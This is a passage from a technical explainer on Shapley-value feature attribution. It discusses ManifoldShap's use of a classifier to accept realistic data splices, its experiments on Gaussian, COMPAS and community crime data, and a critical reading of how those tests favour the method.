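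An analyst can estimate the denominator by counting accepted splices, which requires only data rows and the classifier's yes-or-no decisions. If the classifier accepts 5% of splices, getting one usable input takes 20 draws on average.

That decision can determine the attributions. In the rare-postcode table, all four cells pass a probability threshold of 0.001, which gives the interventional attributions of 0.5 for income and 0 for the postcode. With a threshold of 0.01, low earners in the postcode are excluded, so everybody left in the postcode has a high income and the two features get about 0.25 each. For continuous features, a density threshold also depends on the encoding, the problem Le Lan and Dinh describe.

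Taufiq and colleagues tested ManifoldShap on two Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.85 and the model f = x₁. ManifoldShap ranked the unused feature x₂ first for 4% of explicands, random-baseline JBshap for about 20%, and the conditional rule for over 30%. The interventional rule never ranked it first. After they altered the model outside a region estimated to hold 99.9% of the data, the interventional rule ranked x₂ first for more than half of the explicands, and ManifoldShap for about 10%.

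They found a similar pattern on the COMPAS records and on crime data for US communities, using models whose output depended only on race for realistic inputs. ManifoldShap ranked race first in most cases. The other three rules more often ranked one of two added columns first, although the models used those columns only for unrealistic inputs.

Both tests favor ManifoldShap in two ways. The altered models differed from the originals only in the region that the method ignores. Accuracy was also measured against the original model's interventional values, and the conditional rule was bound to give the added columns credit because they were strongly correlated with race. The experiments show that ManifoldShap can approximate interventional values when a model behaves oddly on unrealistic inputs, if the analyst has identified the right region.

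Another test used density estimates of varying quality and 50 features with pairwise correlations of 0.9. The table shows the share of explicands for which each method ranked the only relevant feature first.

| Density estimate | ManifoldShap | Random-baseline JBshap |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 rounds of training | 79.9% | 17.5% |
| After 50 rounds | 78.5% | 15.0% |
| After 200 rounds | 80.2% | 10.0% |
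| Exact density | 81.0% | 13.1% |

Taufiq and colleagues read this as evidence that ManifoldShap is less sensitive to errors in the density. Its results do vary less, but JBshap's poor performance came mainly from explaining f·p instead of f, because even with the exact density (last row) it ranked the relevant feature first only 13.1% of the time.

ManifoldShap works less well when the likely region is thin. At a correlation of 0.99, two Gaussian features almost always have nearly equal values, so the classifier rejects most splices and the attributions resemble conditional ones. Shrinking the region has a similar effect. With a sine-shaped relationship between two features, the attributions to the unused feature were no longer centred on zero once the region covered only 80% of the data. An unused feature is certain to get no credit only if its value never affects whether the classifier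 accepts a splice.
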